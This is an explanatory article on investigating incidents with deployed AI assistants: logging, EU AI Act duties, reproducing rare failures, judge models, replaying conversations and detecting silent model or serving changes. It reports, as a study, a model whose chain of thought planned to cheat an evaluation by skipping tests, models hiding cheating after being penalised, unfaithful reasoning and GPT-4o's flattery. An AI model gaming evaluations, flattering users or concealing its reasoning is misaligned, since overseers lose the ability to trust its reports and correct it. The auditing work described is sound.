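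A report should mark which of its facts are known, estimated or unknown. The incident template from Sidhu and colleagues asks reporters to label dates and numbers this way, and the same labels suit every row in the list of ten records. The clinic might write that the model version is known from the name returned with the reply, the prompt revision is estimated from the release history, and the state of memory is unknown. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade each causal claim in a report separately, so that strong evidence about the look-up doesn't make a guess about the weights seem more certain. A claim shouldn't get a higher grade than the weakest fact it depends on. If the clinic doesn't know what was in the patient's stored memory, for example, it can't be highly confident that memory played no part.

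### Asking the model why

When a log has a gap, someone will suggest asking the assistant what happened. For example, an engineer might paste in the conversation and ask, "Why did you tell her that ibuprofen was safe?" The reply will be fluent and probably plausible.

An assistant's explanation of its earlier answer is weak evidence, because the model has no record of the calculation behind that answer. It writes a likely explanation from the transcript, and after an update it may be a different model. Models don't reliably describe their own workings even immediately after a calculation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying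 the one. The assistant's explanation can still suggest something to check, such as a document it mentions.

A recorded chain of thought, the working text that many models write before they reply, is better evidence because the model wrote it at the time and used it as input for the reply. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study of OpenAI's models in which the chain of thought contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping its tests. An investigator who finds "the look-up returned nothing, so I'll assume no other medicines" in the clinic's log has a strong lead.

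An omission from the chain of thought is much weaker evidence. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to the same questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. These are older models answering test questions, and the rates may well differ in a long medical conversation. But a chain of thought that never mentions the outdated leaflet doesn't rule it out as a cause. Training can also make the chain of thought less reliable. Ezell and colleagues also report that when developers penalise a model for reasoning about cheating, it can learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

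A better test than either substitute is for the engineers to run the input many times without the leaflet and see whether the harmful replies become rarer.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these records for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Under the Act, the provider is whoever puts the system on the market under its own name, which could be the company that built an assistant rather than the one that trained the model inside it.

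Six months is much longer than 30 days, but a family may need even more time to connect a death with a chatbot. For most systems, Article 12 also describes what the logs must make possible, such as identifying risks, but leaves the choice of fields open. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the Act doesn't define model version attestation either, so even with a compliant log, the provider's word may be the only evidence of which model was running.

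Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the deadlines as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The provider must then investigate, but under paragraph 6 it must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

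According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Since Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, paragraph 6 will presumably have little practical effect before those dates.

Paragraph 6 creates an awkward choice for anyone whose system is still doing harm. Restoring the clinic's old prompt would prevent most of the harmful replies, but it would also change the system under investigation. The paragraph applies to investigations that alter the system, and it isn't clear whether an emergency repair counts as one. The provider only has to inform the authorities first and doesn't need to wait for permission. If the rule applied to the clinic, the cautious course would be to save revision 31 with the index and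 settings, notify the authority, and restore revision 30 the same morning.

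## Reproducing a failure that happens only sometimes

Once the clinic has saved its records, its engineers can send the patient's logged input to the same model version again. Suppose they do this 20 times, and every reply tells her to ask a pharmacist first. Twenty runs are too few to close the complaint as not reproducible. If the assistant calls ibuprofen safe in 2% of its replies to that input, a set of 20 runs will contain no such reply about two times in three.

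### Why the same input gives different replies

Most of the variation comes from the random draw of words. Replies still vary at temperature zero, even though the serving software then always takes the most probable word. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that in repeated runs at temperature zero, about 24% of GPT-4o-mini's outputs and 9% of Llama 3.1 8B's were distinct.

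Most later work on this problem starts from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A reply therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a server given exactly the same set of requests produces the same results, which counts against the explanation engineers had often given, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

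To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then replaced the chip routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 short replies from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some optimization.

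The rounding differences are tiny and change a word only when two candidates are nearly tied, but after that the texts diverge quickly. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and then again in changing batches. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, but most replies diverged almost immediately after the first mismatch.

SGLang, an open-source serving program, adopted the fix within weeks, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), but providers have reason not to turn it on for everyone because it can slow the server. When Gond and colleagues added one request that needed repeatable output to ten that didn't, the server's speed was 56% lower than with eleven ordinary requests. In *CoRun* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% and recovered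 much of the speed by padding every batch to one fixed size, though their guarantee holds only on the same hardware and software. According to *Vosti* (2026), identical arithmetic isn't enough if the scheduler or cache supplies different input. Repeatable serving therefore helps an investigator who can rebuild the original machine, which a clinic that rents its model usually can't do.

A clinic has to replay the input with the settings that were in force during the incident, rather than at temperature zero to get stable results. At temperature zero the software would never pick "safe" in the ibuprofen sentence, so a failure that reaches one patient in forty would not show up in the test.

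Some deployers can no longer choose those settings. According to Anthropic's *Class*, a page of its developer documentation, models released after Claude Opus 4.6 reject any temperature except 1.0. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models don't support the temperature setting either, but that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, accepted a temperature of zero for them without an error. If the clinic moved to such a model through such a service, the "temperature stays at 0.5" control in its hazard log could stop working without anybody noticing.

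### How many runs are enough

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.02 and n = 20, this is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure, the engineers need (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) runs, rounded up.

| Failure rate | Chance that 20 runs are all clean | Runs needed for a 95% chance of one failure |
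|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The same formula, solved for the failure rate, gives the highest rate still consistent with a clean result. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. Zero failures in 300 runs therefore puts that limit at about 1%. If the assistant sends 100,000 such replies a month, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 harmful ones. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that, because of scale, behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in deployment.

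Comparing two versions takes many more runs than finding one failure. With the usual conventions (a 5% risk of reporting a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting one that is), each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. For rates of 1% and 2%, that is 7.84 × 0.0295/0.0001, or about 2,300 per version. The clinic's two-by-two table had rates from 1 to 20 harmful replies per 1,000. By this formula, which is rough when failures are so few, about 450 runs per version separate 1 from 20, but separating 1 from 2 takes about 23,500. The clinic can cheaply establish that the two changes together did serious damage. It would have to spend far more to show that the new model did any harm by itself.

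These formulas assume a single failure rate. An average of 2% across many patients' questions could mean that every question fails one time in fifty, or that one question in fifty fails every time. In the second case, rerunning this patient's input would reproduce the harm immediately. The engineers should therefore measure two rates separately, one from running her exact input many times and one from running a wide set of similar questions. A verdict from a single run can also be unreliable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B refused requests and compared the verdict from one run with the verdict from five. The two verdicts agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but 90.3% at temperature 1.

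Some failures can be studied with less computation than repeated runs require. According to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, callers can ask for the probability of each token and of a few alternatives at the same position. Where a provider offers this, one call could show that "safe" had a probability of 0.025, which the engineers would otherwise need well over a hundred runs to detect with confidence. This works only if the harm depends on a single word. For longer failures, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that periodically shifts computation toward partly written replies that look likely to end badly. The researchers found this more efficient than plain repetition. The method needs access to the model's internal state, so it suits providers and users of open-weight models, not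 the clinic.

### When another model grades the replies

The engineers will probably have a second model, the judge, mark each reply as harmful or harmless, because nobody at the clinic wants to read 2,300 replies per version. If the judge catches a share s of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, the measured rate is s × p + f × (1 − p), where p is the true rate of harmful replies. When harm is rare, false flags can outnumber correct ones even if f is small.

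Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures (s = 0.9) and wrongly flags 1% of the other outputs (f = 0.01). If the true failure rate rises from 1 per 1,000 in the old system to 20 per 1,000 in the new one, the measured rate rises from 10.9 to 27.8 per 1,000, so a twentyfold increase appears as less than threefold. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which harm occurs in 0.1% of items and the judge wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest, yet about half of its detections are false.

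If the engineers know s and f, they can solve for the true rate: p = (measured rate − f)/(s − f). Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating s and f from replies that people have labelled. This takes many labelled replies. Suppose a pharmacist labels 500 replies as harmless and the judge flags 5 of them. The best estimate of f is 1%, but anything from about 0.3% to 2.3% fits the data. For the old system, whose true rate is 1 per 1,000, the corrected figure could then be anywhere from below zero to nearly 9 per 1,000. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because s − f is then close to zero.

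For rare harms it's better to have a pharmacist read every flagged reply. In 10,000 replies from the old system the judge would flag about 109, of which 9 would be harmful, and she could sort them in an afternoon. She should also read a random sample of the unflagged replies, because the judge will miss some harmful ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, found that its judge caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns and concluded that a judge's rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate. With a judge that catches one harmful reply in five, the engineers would need 748 runs instead of 149 for a 95% chance of detecting a failure that occurs in 2% of runs.

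When the engineers compare two model versions, they should check the judge against human labels on both. A judge that is accurate on the old model's short answers may wrongly flag the new model's longer ones, which would look like a change in safety.

### Replaying long conversations and agent runs

The ibuprofen question is easy to replay because one logged input contains everything the model received. A long conversation is harder to replay because each reply depends on earlier replies that the model might not write again. The engineers have three ways to deal with this.

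| Method | What the engineers keep | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed history | Every turn before the harmful reply | How often the system responds harmfully at that point | Leaves out how the conversation got there |
| Regenerating every turn | The user's messages | How often those messages lead to harm from the start | Her later messages may answer things the assistant no longer wrote |
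| Simulating the user | A description of her aims and manner | How often conversations like hers go wrong | The result depends on the simulator |

Replaying a conversation's history and starting new conversations can give very different failure rates for the same incident. Suppose one conversation in 50 takes a bad turn early on, and half of those end in harm. Replaying the history of a conversation that took the bad turn gives a failure rate of 50%, while starting new conversations gives 1%. The 50% rate is the right one for judging the final reply, but the 1% rate measures how often the product causes this harm.

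OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test of fixed-history replay. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates they measured after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts (in the categories where both applied). Its estimated rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured ones.

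Williams and colleagues made their largest prediction error on a misbehaviour they call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and the conversations now matched production, so any remaining gap had to come from the replay set-up, such as tools that behaved differently. Set-up differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5 times.

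An investigator should run the same check. Before the clinic's engineers compare old and new versions, they should replay the incident week's inputs on the system as it ran that week. If the logs show 20 harmful replies per 1,000 and the replay produces 3, the replay is missing some condition from that week, perhaps the failed prescription look-ups.

Fixed-history replay also lets researchers run real users' transcripts through other companies' models, which provides useful evidence in disputes over who steered a conversation. But it reveals little about harm that builds up over many turns. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from simulating several turns in early experiments, but they were forecasting average rates across ChatGPT, and a conversation that goes wrong over weeks may be unlike the average.

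If every assistant turn is regenerated, the recorded user messages soon stop fitting the conversation. The patient may ask "so the second one is fine?" when the new replies never mentioned a second medicine. A simulated user, usually another language model, can respond to the assistant's new replies. But as *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) points out, the recorded conversation doesn't determine what the real person would have written after a different reply. The simulator has to keep to her aims and limits and guess the rest.

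When investigators replay a conversation with a simulated user, the simulator's behavior can determine the result. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) paired one simulator with assistants that worded their replies differently. The simulator completed 62.8% of its tasks correctly when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the assistant restated what it had just tried, because the simulator kept losing track of its own attempts. An investigator comparing a terse old model with a chatty new one could mistake the simulator's higher score for an improvement in the model. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates programmers from recorded sessions, proposes sensible checks, such as whether the simulated user behaves the same when the conversation is paraphrased. None of this work involved a frightened or suicidal user, so a simulated conversation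 is weak evidence about what a particular person in that state would have done.

An agent's failure can be harder to reproduce because the agent may have read a web page or database that has since changed. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) list what an investigator can hold constant at each layer. They note that fixing the random seed does not control web pages, database rows or time-outs, and suggest using snapshots or recorded tool results for those. Recordings work only while the agent repeats its original steps. If the replayed assistant looks up "ibuprofen interactions" where the original looked up the patient's prescriptions, no recorded answer exists, and the engineers have to invent one or stop the replay.

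### What a failed reproduction means

Suppose that before testing, the engineers thought the patient's input was equally likely to have a failure rate of 2% or zero. After 20 clean runs, the probability of the 2% fault falls only to 0.67/(0.67 + 1), or 40%. After 149 clean runs, it falls to about 5%.

A replay may not match the conditions of the incident. Anthropic could not reproduce its 2025 compiler fault on one of its models, and internal experiments at first hid one of the Claude Code faults from the company's staff. A replay can also miss a fault because the engineers rebuilt the input wrongly, or because the fault appears only when the server is busy.

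Failing to reproduce a failure doesn't show that it never happened. Evidence for that has to come from the records. If the log holds the harmful reply, clean reruns can't show that the patient never received it. If the only evidence is a screenshot, the engineers should check it against the server's logs, since rerunning the model won't settle whether the screenshot is genuine.

A company that blames chance makes a different mistake, because it describes only the last step of the failure. The random draw explains why this patient got the word "safe" and the previous one didn't, but the weights, the prompt and the settings gave "safe" its probability of 0.025. The clinic can change that probability, for example by lowering the temperature or restoring the old prompt. Similarly, rounding differences caused by batch size may have tipped 8 of the 1,000 Feynman answers toward "New York City",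 but only because the two continuations had almost equal probabilities.

A careful finding would read, "We saw no failures in 300 runs of the logged input with the incident's model version, prompt and settings, so the failure rate under those conditions is below 1% with 95% confidence." If the log contains the harmful reply, the failure rate was above zero at the time of the incident, and the hazard remains unresolved even though nobody has reproduced the failure.

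## Testing for an unannounced change in the model or its serving software

Once the clinic's engineers know how often the assistant fails, they can start testing possible causes. The weights and the serving software are the hardest to examine, because the provider controls both and can change either without telling the clinic. OpenAI has published a detailed account of a bad change to a model's weights, and Anthropic has done the same for faults in its serving software.

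### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The training combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal, a score that steers training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

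OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new version generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a small group the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged flattery, and the launch checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI released the new version because of the good evaluation and A/B results, despite the testers' doubts.

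The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked because the tests counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn them. A good score mostly confirmed that the training had worked. When a company says that a version passed its A/B tests, an investigator should ask what the tests measured and whether the training rewarded the same thing.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was a sensible order for users, since a prompt change takes effect much faster than a rollback. It was a poor order for finding the cause, because it ran two experiments on top of each other. Suppose these were the numbers of flattering replies per 1,000 (the figures are invented):

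| | Original prompt | Patched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous weights | 20 | 15 |
| New weights | 100 | 60 |

Someone watching the live system would have seen the rate of flattering replies rise from 20 to 100, then fall to 60 after the patch and 15 after the rollback. The patch seems to have removed 40 flattering replies and the rollback 45, but the rollback alone would have removed 80, taking the rate from 100 to 20. The live sequence ends with the old weights under the patched prompt, and OpenAI did not say whether it withdrew the patch afterwards. A user who had been chatting since Friday also still had the flattering replies in the conversation history, which the restored model would have received as input.

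A company can patch immediately to protect users and still run a controlled experiment later if it saves both prompts and both sets of weights. It can then replay the weekend's logged conversations through all four combinations. The rollback may also provide a comparison. If some users got the old version before others that Monday, both versions were answering under the same prompt at the same time, and logs that recorded the version behind each reply would show the difference.

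The best evidence that the new weights caused the flattery is that it appeared with the update, before OpenAI patched the prompt. There is less evidence about what went wrong in training. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its fuller account of 2 May, it blamed the combination of changes and called this an early assessment. It described no test in which it removed one training change at a time from the finished version. An investigator could therefore attribute the flattery to the new weights with high confidence, but to the feedback signal with much less.

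### Anthropic's three serving faults

In Anthropic's case, the fault was in the serving system, not the weights. On 5 August 2025 the system began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming context window of a million tokens, and these servers gave worse replies. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted.

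On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured its servers that run on TPUs, one of the three kinds of chip it uses. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

The history of the third fault began in December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable word at temperature zero. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and parts used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different words first. Anthropic added a workaround. In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), it released new code that fixed this mismatch, and it removed the workaround, which it considered no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second problem.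 To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable words, and that method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Suppose the software drops "not" as a candidate for the next word in the ibuprofen sentence and draws from "something" (0.07) and "safe" (0.025). The probability of "safe" then rises from one in forty to 0.025/0.095, or about one in four, even though the weights, prompt and temperature are unchanged.

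A but-for test on the August release would correctly identify the removal of the workaround as a cause, since restoring it would have stopped the symptoms. But the approximate method would still have been faulty. Anthropic switched to an exact method. A hazard log should list both the missing workaround and the fault it concealed.

| Fault | Period on Anthropic's own service | Models | Amazon and Google customers |
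|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | From 5 August; fix began 4 September | Sonnet 4 | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at Amazon, under 0.0004% at Google |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4 and 4.1 (until 28 August), Sonnet 4 | Unaffected |
| Compiler fault | Late August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Unaffected |

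Anthropic says the resulting complaints looked like random, inconsistent degradation. Its routing was "sticky", so a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent back there for follow-up messages. One programmer could therefore keep getting poor responses while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing, and both of their reports would be accurate.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A small share of misrouted requests also barely changes an average score. If a benchmark of 1,000 questions normally gives a score of 80% and misrouted requests score 60%, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the score by 0.16 points, and misrouting 16% lowers it by 3.2 points. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. These drops appear only if the benchmark runs on the live service, where Anthropic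 has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its staff did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change, which had seemed ordinary, so a record of system changes should include routine ones.

Customers can run a test based on the last column of the table. If the clinic buys the same dated model both directly and through Amazon, and performance drops only on the direct route, the serving software is the most likely cause, since the weights should be the same on both. The test can mislead if the two companies install new weights on different days.

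### Sending the same questions on a schedule

A customer can watch for silent changes by sending the same probe questions with the same settings every day or week and saving the replies. With a closed model, the customer has to start before anything goes wrong, because the earlier replies it saved are the only reference for comparison.

In the best-known early study of this kind, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models got worse on some tasks and better on others. GPT-4 followed users' instructions less often in June, while GPT-3.5 showed no consistent change in this respect. The study measured drift between versions that the researchers knew were different.

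Many readers took the results to mean that GPT-4 had become less capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour is not a loss of capability. Suppose the clinic's scaffolding detects referrals by looking for the word "pharmacist", and a new model writes "chemist" instead. The measured referral rate falls sharply, although the model refers patients as often as before. This distinction matters more for the repair than for the attribution. If the change in wording makes the scaffolding drop the advice and a patient comes to harm, the new version contributed to the harm, however capable it is. But the clinic can probably fix the problem with a line in the prompt or a better check, without returning to the old model.

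In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found that the behaviour of OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest reversed between August and October 2025, although its name stayed the same. In October they ran 14 conversations of 20 turns each, with another model playing a user who showed signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. They compared the results with a benchmark project's August run of the same 14 scenarios. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October it showed about ten times as much helpful behaviour as harmful behaviour. GPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, which makes it less likely that a difference in the test set-up produced the reversal. The comparison covered only 14 scenarios, and a model did the grading. Still, an investigator who tested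 gpt-5-chat-latest in October to understand a harmful conversation from August would have wrongly cleared the model.

Before interpreting a change, engineers need to know how much an unchanged model's answers vary. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends taking two samples from the same version, checking that the measured difference between them is close to zero, and stating the smallest shift the test could detect. Kaplan notes that in the 2023 ChatGPT study, a version gave a different answer when asked again 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other.

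Kaplan also found two ways for a probe set to miss a harmful change. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. An average over many kinds of behaviour hid the damage because the shift was concentrated in a few. One of the models could also reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. The clinic's probes should therefore ask about medicines and use the clinic's own reasoning setting. They should also be run at a lower setting, in case somebody later turns reasoning down to save money.

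Cost limits how often outsiders can test for unannounced changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes DailyBench, a project that ran a standard benchmark on five models four times a day. The project ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Comparing two piles of replies

A statistical test can use the whole text of each reply, so it needs fewer replies than a benchmark, which records only whether answers are right. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected an average of ten replies to each of 25 prompts from two sources, then tested whether the same model could have produced both sets. Their preferred measure counts the positions at which two replies have the same token.

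For example, suppose replies are 50 tokens long. Two old replies to the same prompt match at 12 positions on average, two new replies also match at 12, and an old and a new reply match at 9. The test statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If nothing has changed, it should be close to zero. To learn how large it gets by chance, the engineers can pool the old and new replies, split them at random into two groups and recompute the statistic, repeating this many times.

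With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time (its median power). The alterations were watermarking, which hides a statistical signature in the text, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money. The test was much weaker at detecting a reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, the mildest form of quantization. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave replies that matched neither the 32-bit nor the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. Services from Together AI, Microsoft's Azure and Deepinfra passed every test. The paper discloses that one of the researchers co-founded Together AI.

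A failed test shows that the replies differ, but not that the service got worse. On coding problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between how much two services' replies differed and how much their accuracy differed (R² = 0.39).

Later tests deal with providers who might cheat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognise benchmark questions and use the advertised model only for those, or mix in replies from a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes this into account. According to *DiFR* (2025), the tester in this method gets one reply per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then ranks the service's reply among them. If the service is running the same model, its reply is equally likely to land at any rank.

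These tests can miss a provider that substitutes another model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, simulated a provider that answers 10% of requests with a cheaper model. With 200 requests, adapted versions of the two-sample test and the rank test never detected the substitution. TokenRhythm's method measures how surprising each reply would be if it came from the advertised model. It then adjusts for differences that affect every reply, such as the provider's choice of temperature, and counts the replies that remain very surprising. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for under $0.16 in fees, and wrongly flagged a service that made no substitutions at most 6.9% of the time.

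In all three of the weaker results, the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model. In one of them, the method caught none of the cases at 10% substitution and only 7% at 25%. This case is the most relevant to someone investigating a silent update, because a provider is most likely to swap one release of a model for another. Both this method and the rank test need the advertised model's weights, so they don't work on closed models such as GPT-4o.

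Outright substitution is a bigger worry for anyone who buys access through an unofficial reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three such services that claimed to offer models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Of the 24 endpoints they checked (an endpoint is one model at one service), 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares replies with those of known models. On MedQA, a medical benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that different behaviour doesn't identify the cause, and that a fingerprint match supports a substitution claim but doesn't prove it.

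### Tracking token probabilities

Some providers return the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens, which carry far more information than the one token the software picked. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" and ask for a one-token reply with its probabilities. Server load makes the probabilities vary slightly, so they average repeated readings and test whether the averages have changed. Retraining usually alters all of a model's weights a little, so even a meaningless prompt can reveal a change made for an unrelated purpose. On small open models, the method could detect a single step of additional training.

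Researchers tracked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were to open-weight models, whose users might have expected more stability. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned probabilities.

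Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes without the probabilities. They search for very short prompts for which two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely start of the response. At temperature zero, the service sometimes returns one word and sometimes the other, and a tiny change in the model usually breaks the tie. They monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight. The method works best near temperature zero, so it would probably lose much of its sensitivity on the newer Claude models, which accept only a temperature of 1.0.

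The figures below come from two studies by overlapping research groups, who tested their own methods against others on small open models they had deliberately altered. The score is the chance that a method rates an altered model as more different from the original than it rates another sample of the original. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Method | What the tester sends | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
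|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Two-sample test | 25 prompts, 50-token replies | 0.67 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | One letter, one-token reply | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Tied prompts | 5 tiny prompts, 3 times each | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from the 2026 study, which used more models and some subtler changes, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the others. The two-sample test scores worse here than in Gao's study because many of these changes were much smaller than quantization, and a clinic may not care about changes that small.

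The lightweight methods can't distinguish new weights from new serving software, and a shift in the most likely word after "x" doesn't show whether the model's answers about ibuprofen have changed. Engineers can use these methods to decide when to test the medical questions, which often required thousands of runs under the last section's formulas.

Probes also work best when a change affects every request. If Anthropic's early misrouting had affected hourly probes at random, the 24 probes sent each day would have included a misrouted one only about one day in six. A customer would have needed 373 separate conversations for a 95% chance of encountering the fault, and would then have had to recognise it. The conversations must be separate because follow-up messages tend to go to the same server.

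### What pinning a version fixes

A deployer pins a model's version by requesting it by its dated name. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI has a good record of leaving its models unchanged. A probability-tracking study by Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, but about two per endpoint per year at Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models. The researchers detected a change in the GPT-4o sold through Microsoft's Azure, but could not tell whether Microsoft had changed the model or only the machines running it.

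Pinning Sonnet 4 in August 2025 would presumably not have made a customer's requests less likely to be misrouted. Pinning also preserves a version's faults, so a clinic that pins a model that gives careless advice about painkillers will keep getting that advice until it moves to another version.

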